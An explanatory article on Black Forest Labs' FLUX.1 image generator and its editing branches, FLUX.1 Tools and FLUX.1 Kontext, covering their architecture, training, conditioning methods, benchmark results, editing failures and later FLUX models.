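# FLUX.1 Tools and FLUX.1 Kontext: Black Forest Labs' image-editing models

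## How FLUX.1 makes an image and how its versions were released

FLUX.1 is a family of AI models that turn written descriptions into pictures. Two later branches, FLUX.1 Tools and FLUX.1 Kontext, edit existing pictures, including photographs of real people. Black Forest Labs, a German company, developed them all. Its team had earlier created Stable Diffusion, one of the models that brought AI image generation to a wide public. Black Forest Labs (2024) announced its launch, FLUX.1 and $31 million of seed funding on 1 August 2024. By October 2026 it had about 100 staff in Freiburg and San Francisco and had raised more than $450 million, according to Move the Needle's profile *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

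FLUX.1 Tools followed on 21 November 2024, the day fal (2024), which hosts AI models, announced them in its newsletter. The first two versions of Kontext, [pro] and [max], came out on 29 May 2025, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Kontext and the BFL Playground* (2025). Both were available only through online services. In June 2025 Black Forest Labs released Kontext [dev], which anyone can download. It has since released newer generations of models, and published *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) on 3 December 2026.

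At launch, the company promised a detailed technical report on FLUX.1 "in the near future". The next year's report on Kontext, *FLUX.1 Kontext* by Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), has one short section on FLUX.1 itself. In *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, Greenberg (2025) worked out much of the rest from the public code. This unofficial account agrees with the company's wherever both describe the same part of the architecture. The training data cannot be determined from the code, and Greenberg notes that the company has not disclosed the data or the training settings.

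### Pixels, latents and tokens

FLUX.1 works on a compressed numerical form of the picture, called the latent. A separate network, the autoencoder, has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. According to Greenberg's reading of the code, the latent is a grid with one-eighth the picture's width and height, and each cell holds 16 numbers, one per channel. A color picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, three per pixel. Its latent is 128 × 128 × 16, or 262,144 numbers, a twelfth as many.

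FLUX.1's autoencoder uses sixteen channels, while early Stable Diffusion's used four. To see how much the extra channels help, Batifol and colleagues ran 4,096 images through the encoder and straight back through the decoder, then compared the results with the originals. FLUX.1's autoencoder reached 31.1 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity, against 25.0 for Stable Diffusion's. Very roughly, that corresponds to a typical error of 7 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 14 for the older autoencoder. The images were small (256 × 256), and this is the company's own test. The autoencoder's accuracy matters for editing because a photograph that goes through it comes back slightly different even if the model changes nothing in between.

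In a later comparison of autoencoders, Black Forest Labs gave editing as the reason for FLUX.1's larger latent. It trained the same type of image generator on latents from several autoencoders. The generator trained on FLUX.1's latents scored 10.1 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, while the one trained on Stable Diffusion's scored 7.7. So FLUX.1's latents, which keep more of the picture's detail, were also harder for a model to learn to produce.

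The main network is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers that represents a small unit of text or image. FLUX.1 turns a latent into tokens by grouping the cells of the grid two by two, a rearrangement that needs no learned parameters, as *Lotus-2* (2025) explains. Four cells of 16 numbers make one token of 64 numbers, so the 128 × 128 grid becomes 64 × 64.

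A 1024 × 1024 image therefore becomes 4,096 tokens, each covering a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. *MotifFlow* (2026) and *DifFRACT* (2026), two papers that analyze the downloadable model, both report 1,024 tokens at 512 × 512, as expected for a quarter of the area. The grouping greatly reduces computation because the transformer compares every token with every other. There are about 17 million pairs with 4,096 image tokens, compared with about 268 million if the 16,384 cells were left ungrouped.

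FLUX.1 also receives the prompt as tokens. T5, a Google language model, converts the text into up to 512 of them. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, adds a single list of numbers representing the whole prompt.

### Inside the transformer

The tokens pass through 19 "double-stream" blocks and then 38 "single-stream" blocks. The central operation in each block is attention. The block computes three lists of numbers from every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then uses those weights to average the values, and updates the token with the result. This is how a patch of sky can pick up information from the word "stormy" in the prompt and from the patch of sea below it.

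In a double-stream block, image tokens and text tokens have separate learned weights and interact only in the attention step. A single-stream block uses one shared set of weights for both kinds of token. It also runs attention in parallel with the feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own, whereas a double-stream block runs the two steps in sequence. Greenberg found no documented reason for using both types of block, but guesses that separate weights let the network treat words and image patches differently, while the shared blocks add capacity using fewer resources.

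Every block also receives the current noise level and CLIP's summary of the prompt, which adjust the scale of the values inside the block. Each image token has a position with three coordinates. The first is zero when there is only one image, and the other two are the token's row and column. Kontext later used the first coordinate to distinguish the input image from the one being generated. After the last block, the model drops the text tokens and keeps the image tokens.

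### From noise to picture

FLUX.1 starts a new picture from random noise in the shape of a latent and removes the noise in steps. Its training method, flow matching, teaches the network which way to step. Take the latent of a training image, *x*, and an equally large set of random numbers, *ε*. Choose a value *t* between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives *z*, *t* and the prompt. Its target is the direction that leads from the image to the noise:

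*ε* − *x*

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and this target, averaged over many images, noise samples and values of *t*.

Single numbers show how it works. Let *x* = 2, *ε* = −1 and *t* = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25, and the target is −1 − 2 = −3. Now go backwards. Subtracting *t* times the target from the mixture gives 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2, the original image value. A network that predicted the direction perfectly could recover the image from any mixture in one jump. (Greenberg's notation runs time the other way, with noise at 0 and the image at 1, so the signs there are reversed.)

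In practice one jump is not enough, because a noisy mixture fits many different images. Suppose that for some prompt half the training values are 2 and half are 4. At *t* = 1 the mixture is all noise, so the prediction with the smallest squared error points to the average, 3, which never occurs in the training data. For pictures, such an average is a blur. The sampler therefore takes a short step, gets a new direction from the network and steps again. In the first example, a step from *t* = 0.25 to *t* = 0.20 moves *z* from 1.25 to 1.25 − 0.05 × (−3) = 1.40, which is the mixture that the rule gives for *t* = 0.20. As the noise decreases, fewer images fit the mixture, and the picture settles on one of them.

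Batifol and colleagues write that generating an image usually takes 50 to 250 evaluations of the network. Once *t* reaches 0, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

The noise levels used in training depend on the size of the picture. In a large picture, many neighboring pixels show nearly the same thing, so averaging them reveals content that the same noise would hide in a small picture. Training on large pictures therefore has to spend more time at high noise levels. The company shifts each noise level *t* to *t*′ = *αt* / (1 + (*α* − 1)*t*). With *α* = 3, which earlier research had found best for going from 256 × 256 to 1024 × 1024, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.75.

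### Why a description cannot preserve a photograph

A text-to-image model learns which pictures go with a description. Many pictures fit a prompt such as "a woman in a red coat on a bridge", and the random noise the model starts from determines which one it produces. Running the same prompt with new noise produces a different woman on a different bridge. A user who has a photograph of a particular woman and wants to change only her coat to green therefore can't do it by writing a new prompt with "green" in it.

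A longer description narrows the range of possible images but still falls far short of specifying one photograph. The prompt can hold 512 tokens, while the latent of a 1024 × 1024 picture holds 262,144 numbers. Some of those numbers determine the exact shape of a face, which words mostly can't describe. Robin Rombach, the company's chief executive, made a broader version of this point to G7 leaders in June 2026, calling language "a compressed, and ultimately limited, representation of the world" in a speech published as Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026).

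An editing model therefore needs the existing picture as conditioning, which is extra input that steers what a model generates. Batifol and colleagues describe a text-to-image model as approximating *p*(*x* | *c*), the distribution of images *x* given an instruction *c*, and Kontext as approximating *p*(*x* | *y*, *c*), where *y* is an existing picture. FLUX.1 Tools use other forms of conditioning, such as a mask that marks the region to repaint.

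Users can get a picture into the plain text-to-image model without any of these. *MotifFlow* runs the sampling steps in reverse, from a finished picture back to noise, and stores some of the transformer's internal values along the way for reuse in a new image. Users can also train the model further on photographs of one subject. Both methods also start from the picture rather than a description of it, but the further training must be repeated for every new subject.

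### Hosted models and downloadable ones

The labels in square brackets indicate where a model runs and, loosely, how the company made it. [pro] models run on servers belonging to Black Forest Labs or its partners, and customers send requests through an API, an interface for other software. FLUX.1 [dev] can be downloaded under a non-commercial licence. FLUX.1 [schnell] (German for "fast") can also be downloaded, but it needs far fewer sampling steps and has a permissive licence. [max] was introduced with Kontext and, like [pro], is only available hosted. Batifol and colleagues say only one thing about its design, that it "uses more compute to improve generative performance".

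The size of FLUX.1 [pro] is a little unclear. Greenberg gives 12 billion parameters for all three original versions, while the news article *Out of the Black Forest* lists the figure for [pro] as undisclosed. The launch announcement's phrase "all public FLUX.1 models" is consistent with both accounts.

The company made FLUX.1 [dev] from [pro] by guidance distillation. Guidance is a common way to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. If the network predicts −2 without the prompt and −3 with it, a guidance strength of 2.5 gives −2 + 2.5 × (−1) = −4.5. Running the network twice doubles the computation, and Batifol and colleagues say guidance can also leave pictures over-saturated. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's output with less computation.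 In guidance distillation, the new model learns to produce the exaggerated prediction in a single pass, with the guidance strength as one more input. The company made Kontext [dev] the same way, but trained it only on editing, not on making pictures from text alone.

FLUX.1 [dev] and Kontext [dev] have open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and some code can run the model. The models are only partly open, because the training data is private and the licence sets conditions.

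Unlike customers of the hosted models, [dev] users can run the model at home, so no prompt or photograph has to leave their computer. The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 dev*, includes instructions for doing so, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes the editing model as small enough for consumer hardware. Its twelve billion parameters take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. The company also provides compressed versions of Kontext [dev] at one byte and half a byte per parameter, which would need roughly 12 and 6 gigabytes, not counting the text encoders.

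A [dev] user can also change the model itself. The experiments in *MotifFlow* alter 26 of its 57 blocks, which would be impossible through an API that only returns finished pictures. The most common shortcut for making lasting changes is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of added weights. The transformer represents each token as 3,072 numbers, so a typical weight matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. A LoRA leaves that matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If these are 3,072 × 16 and 16 × 3,072, they have 98,304 entries together, around 1% of the original. People can train a LoRA on modest equipment and share it with others, who load it on top of the model they already have.

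Black Forest Labs cannot delete copies of a [dev] model that people have already downloaded, even if it stops offering the model. The company has stopped supporting two of the four Tools, Depth and Canny, in its API, according to a notice on its *Introducing FLUX.1 Tools* page, but their weights are still available for download. In a speech to the G7 that Black Forest Labs published, Rombach acknowledged that people can modify open models to produce "unlawful and deeply harmful content" and that a model is difficult to withdraw after its release.

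## FLUX.1 Tools: editing with masks, outlines, depth maps and reference images

The four FLUX.1 Tools differ mainly in how much of the original photograph the model receives. Fill receives everything outside a region the user marks. Canny receives only outlines, and Depth receives only an estimate of how far each point is from the camera. Redux receives the output of a separate network that recognizes what is in a picture. All four start from random noise, as FLUX.1 does with a text prompt alone, and use the photograph only as conditioning.

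This section's example is a 1024 × 1024 pixel photo of a woman in a red coat on a street. Most of what each tool would do to the photo follows from the code in Black Forest Labs' public repository, *FLUX*. The code shows what information the model receives, but not how well the model uses it in any one picture.

### Fill

Fill regenerates a marked region of an image (inpainting) or extends an image beyond its borders (outpainting). The user supplies the image, a text prompt and a mask, which is a second image of the same size containing only black and white pixels. According to Black Forest Labs' *What is FLUX.1 Fill?*, a guide to the hosted version, Fill preserves the black areas and repaints the white ones. Users of the hosted version can make part of the original image transparent instead of sending a separate mask.

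To change the coat, the user paints its area white in the mask and writes "a woman in a green coat". The code fills that area of the photo with mid-gray, and the autoencoder then turns the result into a latent. Like any FLUX.1 latent, it has 64 numbers for each token, or patch of 16 × 16 pixels.

The code doesn't pass the mask through the autoencoder. It cuts the mask into the same 16 × 16 patches and keeps one number per pixel, so each token gets 256 mask numbers and the border of the coat stays exact to the pixel. The model needs the mask as well as the blanked photo because a gray area in the photo could be either a blanked area or a real gray wall.

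Everything then goes into one longer list per token:

64 (noisy image) + 64 (blanked photo) + 256 (mask) = 384 numbers

Fill takes 384 input channels per image token, compared with 64 for the plain text-to-image model. Per cell of the latent grid, that is 96 channels instead of 16. The number of image tokens is still 4,096, so attention takes no more computation. Only the first layer is larger, by about a million weights in a model of 12 billion.

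Sampling changes only the noisy image. The blanked photo and the mask stay the same throughout.

In the public code, Fill regenerates the pixels outside the mask instead of copying them. The sampler begins with noise over the whole picture, including the woman's face, and no step in the sampling loop puts the original back. Her face reappears because the network receives its latent as input and has learned to reproduce what the mask leaves visible. The result should be very close to the original but not identical, since even encoding and decoding an image with the autoencoder changes pixel values slightly. The guide uses the word "preserved", but it's unclear from this whether the hosted version pastes the original pixels back afterwards. Anyone can do that in ordinary image software, though it may leave a visible seam.

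In the example, the woman's face and the street stay almost unchanged. Her pose stays mostly the same because her head, hands and legs are outside the mask, but her arms are under the coat and may end up in a slightly different position. The code blanked the coat before Fill ran, so the model has no information about its collar, buttons or cut. It can only generate a new green coat, not recolor the original.

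The company's own examples are similar. In one, Fill replaces a jacket and the lettering on a neon sign. In another, it turns the film title "KILL BILL" into "FLUX PILL". The ability to swap clothes on a photographed person also makes inpainting open to abuse.

Outpainting uses the same network. The user places the photo on a larger canvas and marks the empty part white. Widening the example to 1536 × 1024 pixels gives 6,144 tokens, of which 2,048 cover street outside the original photo. If the original cuts the woman off at the knees, extending it downwards adds invented lower legs and shoes.

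### Canny and Depth

Canny and Depth reduce the photo to a map, and only the map goes to the model. Black Forest Labs recommended them mainly for "retexturing", which means giving a scene new materials, colors or style while keeping its composition.

The Canny tool is named after a standard edge-detection algorithm, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and draws thin white lines on black where the change is steep. The algorithm uses two thresholds, set at 50 and 200 in the public code. It marks changes above 200 as edges and ignores those below 50. Anything in between counts only if it connects to a stronger edge, which keeps a faint stretch of the coat's outline while dropping isolated specks.

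A depth map is a gray image whose brightness represents distance, with nearer points usually lighter. A single photo doesn't record distance, so Black Forest Labs estimates it with Depth Anything, an existing network trained for this. In the example, the map would show the woman as a light figure against a street that darkens as it recedes.

The code encodes either map with FLUX.1's autoencoder, as it would an ordinary picture, and attaches the result to the noisy image, giving 64 + 64 = 128 numbers per token. There is no mask, so the model generates the whole picture from scratch. Neither map contains the coat's red color, so a user who wants to keep it has to ask for it in the prompt.

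The two maps lose different details. If there is a painted shop sign behind the woman, Canny keeps the outlines of its letters, while Depth loses them because the sign is flat. If she stands in front of a doorway as dark as her coat, Canny may miss part of her silhouette, but Depth can still separate her from the door. Paving stones produce dozens of lines in the Canny map for the new picture to follow. The depth map shows them only as a smooth slope, so the prompt can turn them into grass or water.

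Both tools should preserve her pose, but generally not her face. If her face is large and sharp in the source image, the edge map includes lines around her eyes, nose and mouth, so Canny's output may look somewhat like her, but the map lacks skin tone, shading and most of what makes a face recognizable. The depth map shows little more than the shape of her head. Canny keeps the outline of her coat and perhaps its lapels and pockets, while Depth keeps the coat's bulk. Both keep the street's layout but change its surfaces, colors and light.

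Black Forest Labs released both as full models, which replace FLUX.1 [dev], and as LoRAs, which are small files of weights added to it. The company extracted the Canny LoRA from the full Canny model, according to the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Canny [dev] LoRA*. Extraction usually means subtracting the original weights from the retrained ones and approximating the difference with smaller matrices. The approximation loses some of the difference, which fits the company's description of the full models as offering "maximum performance" and the LoRAs as easier to develop with.

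### Redux

Redux feeds the photo to the transformer alongside the text. The code first shrinks the photo to 384 × 384 pixels. SigLIP, a Google network trained, like CLIP, to match images with captions, then divides it into 27 × 27 patches and produces a list of 1,152 numbers for each. Two more layers, the part Black Forest Labs trained for Redux, convert each list into a token of 4,096 numbers, the same length as a T5 text token. The code appends these 729 tokens to the prompt's tokens, and the transformer processes them all as if they were text.

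The two layers have about 64.5 million parameters, roughly half a percent as many as the main model. Redux is therefore an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Black Forest Labs' repository page on Redux, *image variation*, lists it for both FLUX.1 [dev] and [schnell].

Redux loses detail partly because the photo is shrunk. If the woman's face is 100 pixels wide, it shrinks to about 38, and fewer than three patches fit across it. SigLIP's training also contributes, because matching a photo to the caption "woman in a red coat on a street" requires recognizing the coat and the street, but not recording the exact distance between her eyes. The size of SigLIP's output is not the cause, since it contains about 840,000 numbers for the photo, more than three times as many as the photo's latent. Redux also preserves less information about where things are. FLUX.1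 gives each ordinary image token a row and a column, but it gives every Redux token position zero, as it does for text, so any information about where the woman was standing has to come from SigLIP's output.

So Redux would probably return a different woman in a different red coat on a different street, in a roughly similar pose. In this example it is the only tool likely to keep the coat red without a prompt, and the only one that doesn't hold any part of the picture fixed. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs expands FLUX.1 with four new AI tools* describes one of the company's demonstrations, a still life with a coffee cup and a pastry, in which the basic arrangement stays the same across the versions while the perspective, lighting and shadows change.

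The downloadable Redux takes an image and no prompt, according to ComfyUI, a program for running image models. The hosted version also accepts a prompt, so a customer could ask for the street scene as a watercolor. The public code doesn't prevent a [dev] user from adding a prompt, since it runs one through T5 anyway, but the company offers restyling by prompt only in the hosted version.

### How the company ranked its tools

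At launch, Black Forest Labs published these comparisons:

| Tool | Company's result | Rivals it named |
|---|---|---|
| Fill | [pro] first, [dev] second | Ideogram 2.0; an inpainting model from AlimamaCreative |
| Depth | Better than the named rival | Midjourney ReTexture |
| Canny | [pro] first, [dev] second | None |
| Redux | "State-of-the-art" in image variation | None |

The announcement gives the rankings without scores, so a reader can't tell a narrow lead from a wide one. It links to separate benchmark pages instead of describing the test pictures or how the company judged the results. The Decoder reported the results as the company's claims and reported no tests of its own.

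For Fill, the comparison with Alimama's FLUX-Controlnet-Inpainting is more informative than the one with Ideogram 2.0, because Fill and Alimama's model are both built on FLUX.1. Alimama's model leaves the original network in place and steers it with a second one, while Black Forest Labs built inpainting into the main network. A win over Alimama's model would suggest that Black Forest Labs' way of adding the mask works better, or that the company had better training data for the task. A win over Ideogram 2.0, a separate company's closed product, could come from any part of the system.

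For Depth, the company reported that [pro] gave more varied pictures and [dev] more consistent ones. A model that follows the depth map closely has less freedom to vary. [pro] would therefore suit a user who wants many ideas for a street scene, and [dev] one who wants the same street in different styles.

None of these results measures how closely a face outside the mask matches the original after the edit, which is what matters most to someone editing a portrait.

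### The end of support for Canny and Depth

Black Forest Labs announced on 3 October 2025 that it would deprecate the hosted versions of Canny and Depth, and did so on 31 October, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). It directed customers to FLUX1.1 [pro], a newer text-to-image model, or to Kontext [pro], which edits from a written instruction and needs no mask. Neither is a dedicated model for edge or depth maps. The same day, the company closed its service for training customized models, including customized versions of Fill. The standard versions of Fill and Redux stayed available.

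The company has also stopped maintaining the downloadable Canny and Depth models, but their weights remain on the hosting site Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Tools* collection page there gives an undated count of about 9,000 downloads for the full Canny model and 9,500 for the full Depth model, plus 5,300 for the Canny LoRA and 6,200 for the Depth LoRA. Fill has about 50,000 and Redux about 82,000. Downloading a model requires only an account, some contact details and acceptance of the licence.

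Black Forest Labs now uses the name "FLUX Tools" for a newer set of hosted services. Two of them, released in May 2026, handle tasks that Fill also performs. One extends pictures and the other removes whatever the user masks, both without a prompt. Fill regenerates the whole picture, whereas the company advertises that FLUX 3 Image, from October 2026, makes "pixel-exact local edits" that leave everything outside the chosen element unchanged. On its website, the company now lists FLUX.1 among its older models and instructs AI agents not to recommend it for new projects.

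## FLUX.1 Kontext: editing a photo by written instruction

With FLUX.1 Kontext, a user can upload the photo of the woman in the red coat and write "make her coat green". Kontext receives the whole photo without a mask, so unlike Fill, it can keep the coat's collar and buttons.

Kontext approximates the distribution *p*(*x* | *y*, *c*), which covers every acceptable target image *x* for a context image *y* (the user's photo) and an instruction *c*. For the instruction "Make her coat green", that means every green-coat version of the photo, with slightly different greens and folds. To edit, the network has to learn how pairs of images relate. In this example, it should leave the woman's face unchanged, although the instruction doesn't mention it. If the user supplies no photo, *y* is empty and the same network makes a picture from text alone.

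### How the photo enters the model

The autoencoder turns the context image into a latent, and Kontext appends the resulting tokens to those of the target, the image it is generating. The target tokens start as noise, while the context tokens encode the clean photo. In each attention step, a target token can draw on any part of the photo and on the instruction.

Batifol and colleagues also tried joining the photo to the noisy image by channel, as Fill, Canny and Depth do, but it performed worse in initial experiments. They give no figures or explanation. One plausible reason is that joining by channel pairs each patch of the photo with the same place in the new image. That suits Fill, where everything outside the mask stays in place. But if the instruction is to show the woman from behind in a cinema, her coat should appear in a different part of the image. Appending tokens also lets the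 two images differ in size and shape, so a user can turn an upright portrait into a wide picture.

To tell the two sets of tokens apart, Kontext uses the first of FLUX.1's three position coordinates:

target token: (0, *h*, *w*)

token from context image *i*: (*i*, *h*, *w*)

A patch of the woman's face at row 20, column 30 of the photo has position (1, 20, 30), and the same spot in the new picture has position (0, 20, 30). FLUX.1 encodes each token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on that position, so the match between two tokens depends on the difference between their positions. For the same spot in the two pictures, that difference is always one in the first coordinate and zero in the others. In principle, the network can therefore learn one rule for copying an unchanged patch and apply it anywhere in the picture.

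The extra tokens require much more computation. A 1024 × 1024 context image doubles the image tokens from 4,096 to 8,192, which quadruples the number of token pairs that attention compares, from about 17 million to 67 million. (With the 512 text tokens included, the factor is about 3.6.) The computation in steps that process each token separately only doubles. A second context image of the same size would raise the number of pairs to nine times the original, while a single 512 × 512 context image adds only 1,024 tokens. Joining by channel would have avoided nearly all of this extra computation.

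### Training

Black Forest Labs started from a checkpoint (a saved copy) of a trained FLUX.1 text-to-image model and trained it further on millions of examples, each with a context image, an instruction and a target image. The company mixed in ordinary text-to-image examples, without context tokens, so that the model could still generate images from text alone. Batifol and colleagues criticize earlier editing models for learning from artificially generated pairs, which pass on the faults of the system that produced them. They say only that the company "collected and curated" its own pairs.

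FLUX.1 Kontext uses the same flow-matching rule as FLUX.1, with the photo as an extra input. The photo makes the network's early predictions much less ambiguous. If the prompt alone allows values of 2 and 4, but the photo shows that 4 is right for this woman's face, the network can move towards 4 from the first step instead of towards the average.

For [pro], the company then applied latent adversarial diffusion distillation, which lets the model produce good pictures in far fewer steps. "Adversarial" means that a second network learns to distinguish the model's output from reference examples, while the model learns to produce output that the second network can't distinguish from those examples. For [dev], a 12-billion-parameter model that only does editing, the company used guidance distillation instead. Batifol and colleagues acknowledge that distillation can leave visible artifacts.

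The architecture accepts any number of context images, but the company trained Kontext with only one at a time.

### The company's own tests

Black Forest Labs built KontextBench to compare Kontext with its rivals. It contains 1,026 image-and-prompt pairs gathered from users. The prompts apply to 108 base images, including personal photos, artworks and AI-generated pictures. Human judges compared the models' results.

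| Task | Typical request | Prompts | Kontext's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local editing | Change the color of a car | 416 | First |
| Global editing | Cover the whole scene in snow | 262 | Second, to OpenAI's gpt-image-1 |
| Character reference | Put this person in a new setting | 193 | First |
| Text editing | Change the words on a sign | 92 | First |
| Style reference | Draw something new in this style | 63 | Second, to Runway's Gen-4 References |

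[max] and [pro] take the first places. The benchmark averages between nine and ten prompts per image, so it covers many more kinds of request than kinds of photo. The style result depends on just 63 prompts.

The company also measured whether faces stay the same, using AuraFace, an open face-recognition model from fal. AuraFace turns a face into a list of numbers, and the test compares the lists from before and after an edit by cosine similarity:

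similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. On the character-reference task, Kontext kept faces more similar than every other model tested. Batifol and colleagues then gave Kontext, gpt-image-1 and Gen-4 the same starting picture and the same series of edits, and compared the face after each edit with the original. Similarity fell more slowly for Kontext than for the other two models. The final edit added sunglasses, which lower the score for any model because they hide part of the face.

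That comparison is only one series from one picture. A model that returned the photo untouched would score a perfect 1, so the measure is informative only alongside a check that the model made the requested change. It also doesn't cover the person's hands, clothes or surroundings.

Kontext took 3 to 5 seconds to produce a 1024 × 1024 image, up to ten times faster than competing models. Black Forest Labs timed the models through their APIs, so the results depend partly on the speed of each company's servers.

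### Independent rankings

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, shows voters two edits of the same picture made from the same instruction, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Its *Image Editing Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to September 2026, ranks Kontext [max] 64th of 79 with 927 points, Kontext [pro] 69th with 910 and Kontext [dev] 72nd with 856.

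Most of the models above them are newer, but GPT Image 1, which came out a month before Kontext, ranks 51st with a rating of 982. The gap implies voters would prefer Kontext [max]'s edit to GPT Image 1's about 42% of the time. This weakens any claim that Kontext was the best editor overall in 2025, though it doesn't quite contradict KontextBench, because the leaderboard gives one overall rating and its mix of requests may differ. Kontext [max] would win about 19% of comparisons against the leader, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst.

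The leaderboard supports the company's claims about [dev] more strongly. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* reported that in many categories people preferred [dev] to two other open models, ByteDance's Bagel and HiDream-E1-Full. Artificial Analysis' ratings imply that voters would choose [dev] over Bagel about 62% of the time and over HiDream-E1-Full about 75% of the time.

### Where edits go wrong

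Black Forest Labs published several examples of Kontext failing. In one, a user asks for a green dress on a woman, a beach in the painting behind her and the word "Kontext" on the television. The model makes all three changes and preserves her face. When the prompt also includes a red tablecloth and warmer lighting, the woman looks much less like the one in the original photo, even though neither addition concerns her face.

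Given another user prompt, "move the coffee to the left", Kontext added milk foam but did not move the mug. Willison (2025), in *GenAI Image Editing Showdown*, describes a similar failure in an independent comparison by Shaun Pedicini, who gave seven models 12 editing tasks. One task was to remove all the brown candies from a glass bowl. Only Qwen-Image-Edit succeeded, while Kontext [max] and [dev] both failed.

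Kontext also has no control for the strength of an edit. *SAEdit* (2025) tested two workarounds separately, wording a request in light, medium and extreme versions and varying the guidance strength. Neither gave gradual changes, and both distorted people's proportions, often enlarging the head. These results are visual examples in a paper proposing a rival method, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

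The company's remaining example shows a picture with visible artifacts after six successive edits. This failure matters more than an error such as a misplaced mug, because Black Forest Labs had promoted Kontext at launch as a way to build up a picture step by step "while preserving image quality and character consistency".

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTEdit*, tested this kind of use on 100 series of eight edits. An AI judge marked each result from 0 to 10 for following the latest instruction and for consistency with the original picture, allowing for the changes requested so far. If either mark fell below 6, all later marks in that series became zero. The table gives the average for instructions, then for consistency:

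| After edit | Kontext [dev] | FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | Google's Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.29 / 8.77 | 9.09 / 9.19 | 9.75 / 9.79 |
| 4 | 5.04 / 5.08 | 8.06 / 7.53 | 9.53 / 9.06 |
| 6 | 3.62 / 3.20 | 7.40 / 6.58 | 9.45 / 8.49 |
| 8 | 2.13 / 1.76 | 6.07 / 5.43 | 8.83 / 7.51 |

The zeros make the decline look steeper than a viewer would find it. The pictures from the eighth edit were not necessarily all terrible, even though their average mark was 2.13. Since no mark exceeds 10, at least 22 of the 100 series must have reached that edit without an earlier failure. A separate measure of visual quality, which doesn't add these zeros, fell only from 4.12 to 3.82 out of 5. Most of Kontext's failures were therefore wrong or excessive changes, while picture quality declined more slowly.

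Google's model also had an advantage because it can use the earlier pictures and instructions, while the two FLUX models received only the latest picture and the current request. Bagel, which can also use the history, scored slightly above Kontext [dev] for the first three edits but followed instructions less well from the fourth edit on. This gives some support to Kontext's reputation for holding up over several edits, at least compared with an open model of its own generation. The test did not include [pro] or [max].

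In *ACEdit*, Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) explain why repeated editing degrades pictures. Editing models usually learn from clean input images, but from the second edit onwards the input is the model's own output, which contains small errors. A model that has learned to preserve whatever the instruction doesn't mention may preserve those errors too, then add new ones. The researchers tested FLUX.2 [klein], a newer model from Black Forest Labs, and found that pictures lost detail and shifted in color over a sequence of edits, even when many of the instructions were "keep the image as is".

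To fix this, they trained the model on its own mistakes. During training, the model makes ten edits in a row, each on its previous output, while a second model judges every result against the original picture and all the instructions so far. The training took 4.4 hours on one GPU and produced a LoRA with 0.3% as many weights as the model. On 252 series of ten edits to real photographs, an AI judge's consistency score rose from 3.03 to 3.85 out of 5. When the researchers also gave the editing model the original photo, consistency rose to 4.08, but the model began undoing earlier edits, such as turning a stool it had painted yellow back to blue.

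A user might try to avoid the problem by returning to the original photo and asking for every change in one prompt. *Editing Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) compared this approach with using separate prompts on the smaller, 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein]. As the number of changes grew, the model left out some of them when given a single prompt, while errors accumulated over separate prompts. Kontext's failure with the tablecloth suggests that long prompts can also make the model lose a person's likeness.

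### What the later models changed

FLUX.2, released in November 2025, accepts several context images, as Kontext's design had allowed for. Cloudflare, which offers the [flex] version, lists a limit of eight. A user can supply a photo of a woman and a photo of a coat, then ask for an image of her wearing it. All the main FLUX.2 versions rank above Kontext on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Even the 4-billion-parameter [klein], at 948 points, scores higher than Kontext [max], and it costs $15 per thousand images instead of $80. However, the tests of repeated editing show that FLUX.2 [klein] reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

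In July 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) introduced a base model that learns from images, video and audio together. The company argues that video adds information about how objects move, which a still picture lacks. FLUX 3 Image followed in October. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image*, users make its pixel-exact edits one box at a time. Kontext users could already draw a box or a red ellipse on a photo to point to something, but the mark didn't stop the model from changing the rest of the picture.

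Black Forest Labs announced a smaller open-weight version in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). It accepts up to ten reference images and also confines edits to a box. It has 5.6 billion parameters, less than half as many as Kontext [dev]. In the company's internal tests, it scored 70 Elo points higher in editing than the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [klein], equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons. The hosted version includes "pixel restoration", which keeps unedited regions exactly as they were. The name suggests the service puts the original pixels back after the model has run, which would stop errors from building up in those regions.

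FLUX 3.1 Image, released on 3 December 2026, brought back the mask. The user brushes over an area and describes the change, and the rest of the image stays intact. In one of the company's examples, the user masks a single auditorium seat and writes "Make the seat bright yellow." Unlike Fill, the model recolors the existing seat. Black Forest Labs gives editing times of 4.0 to 4.5 seconds for a one-megapixel image, about the same as Kontext's in 2025. It also reports that FLUX 3.1 Image ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings.

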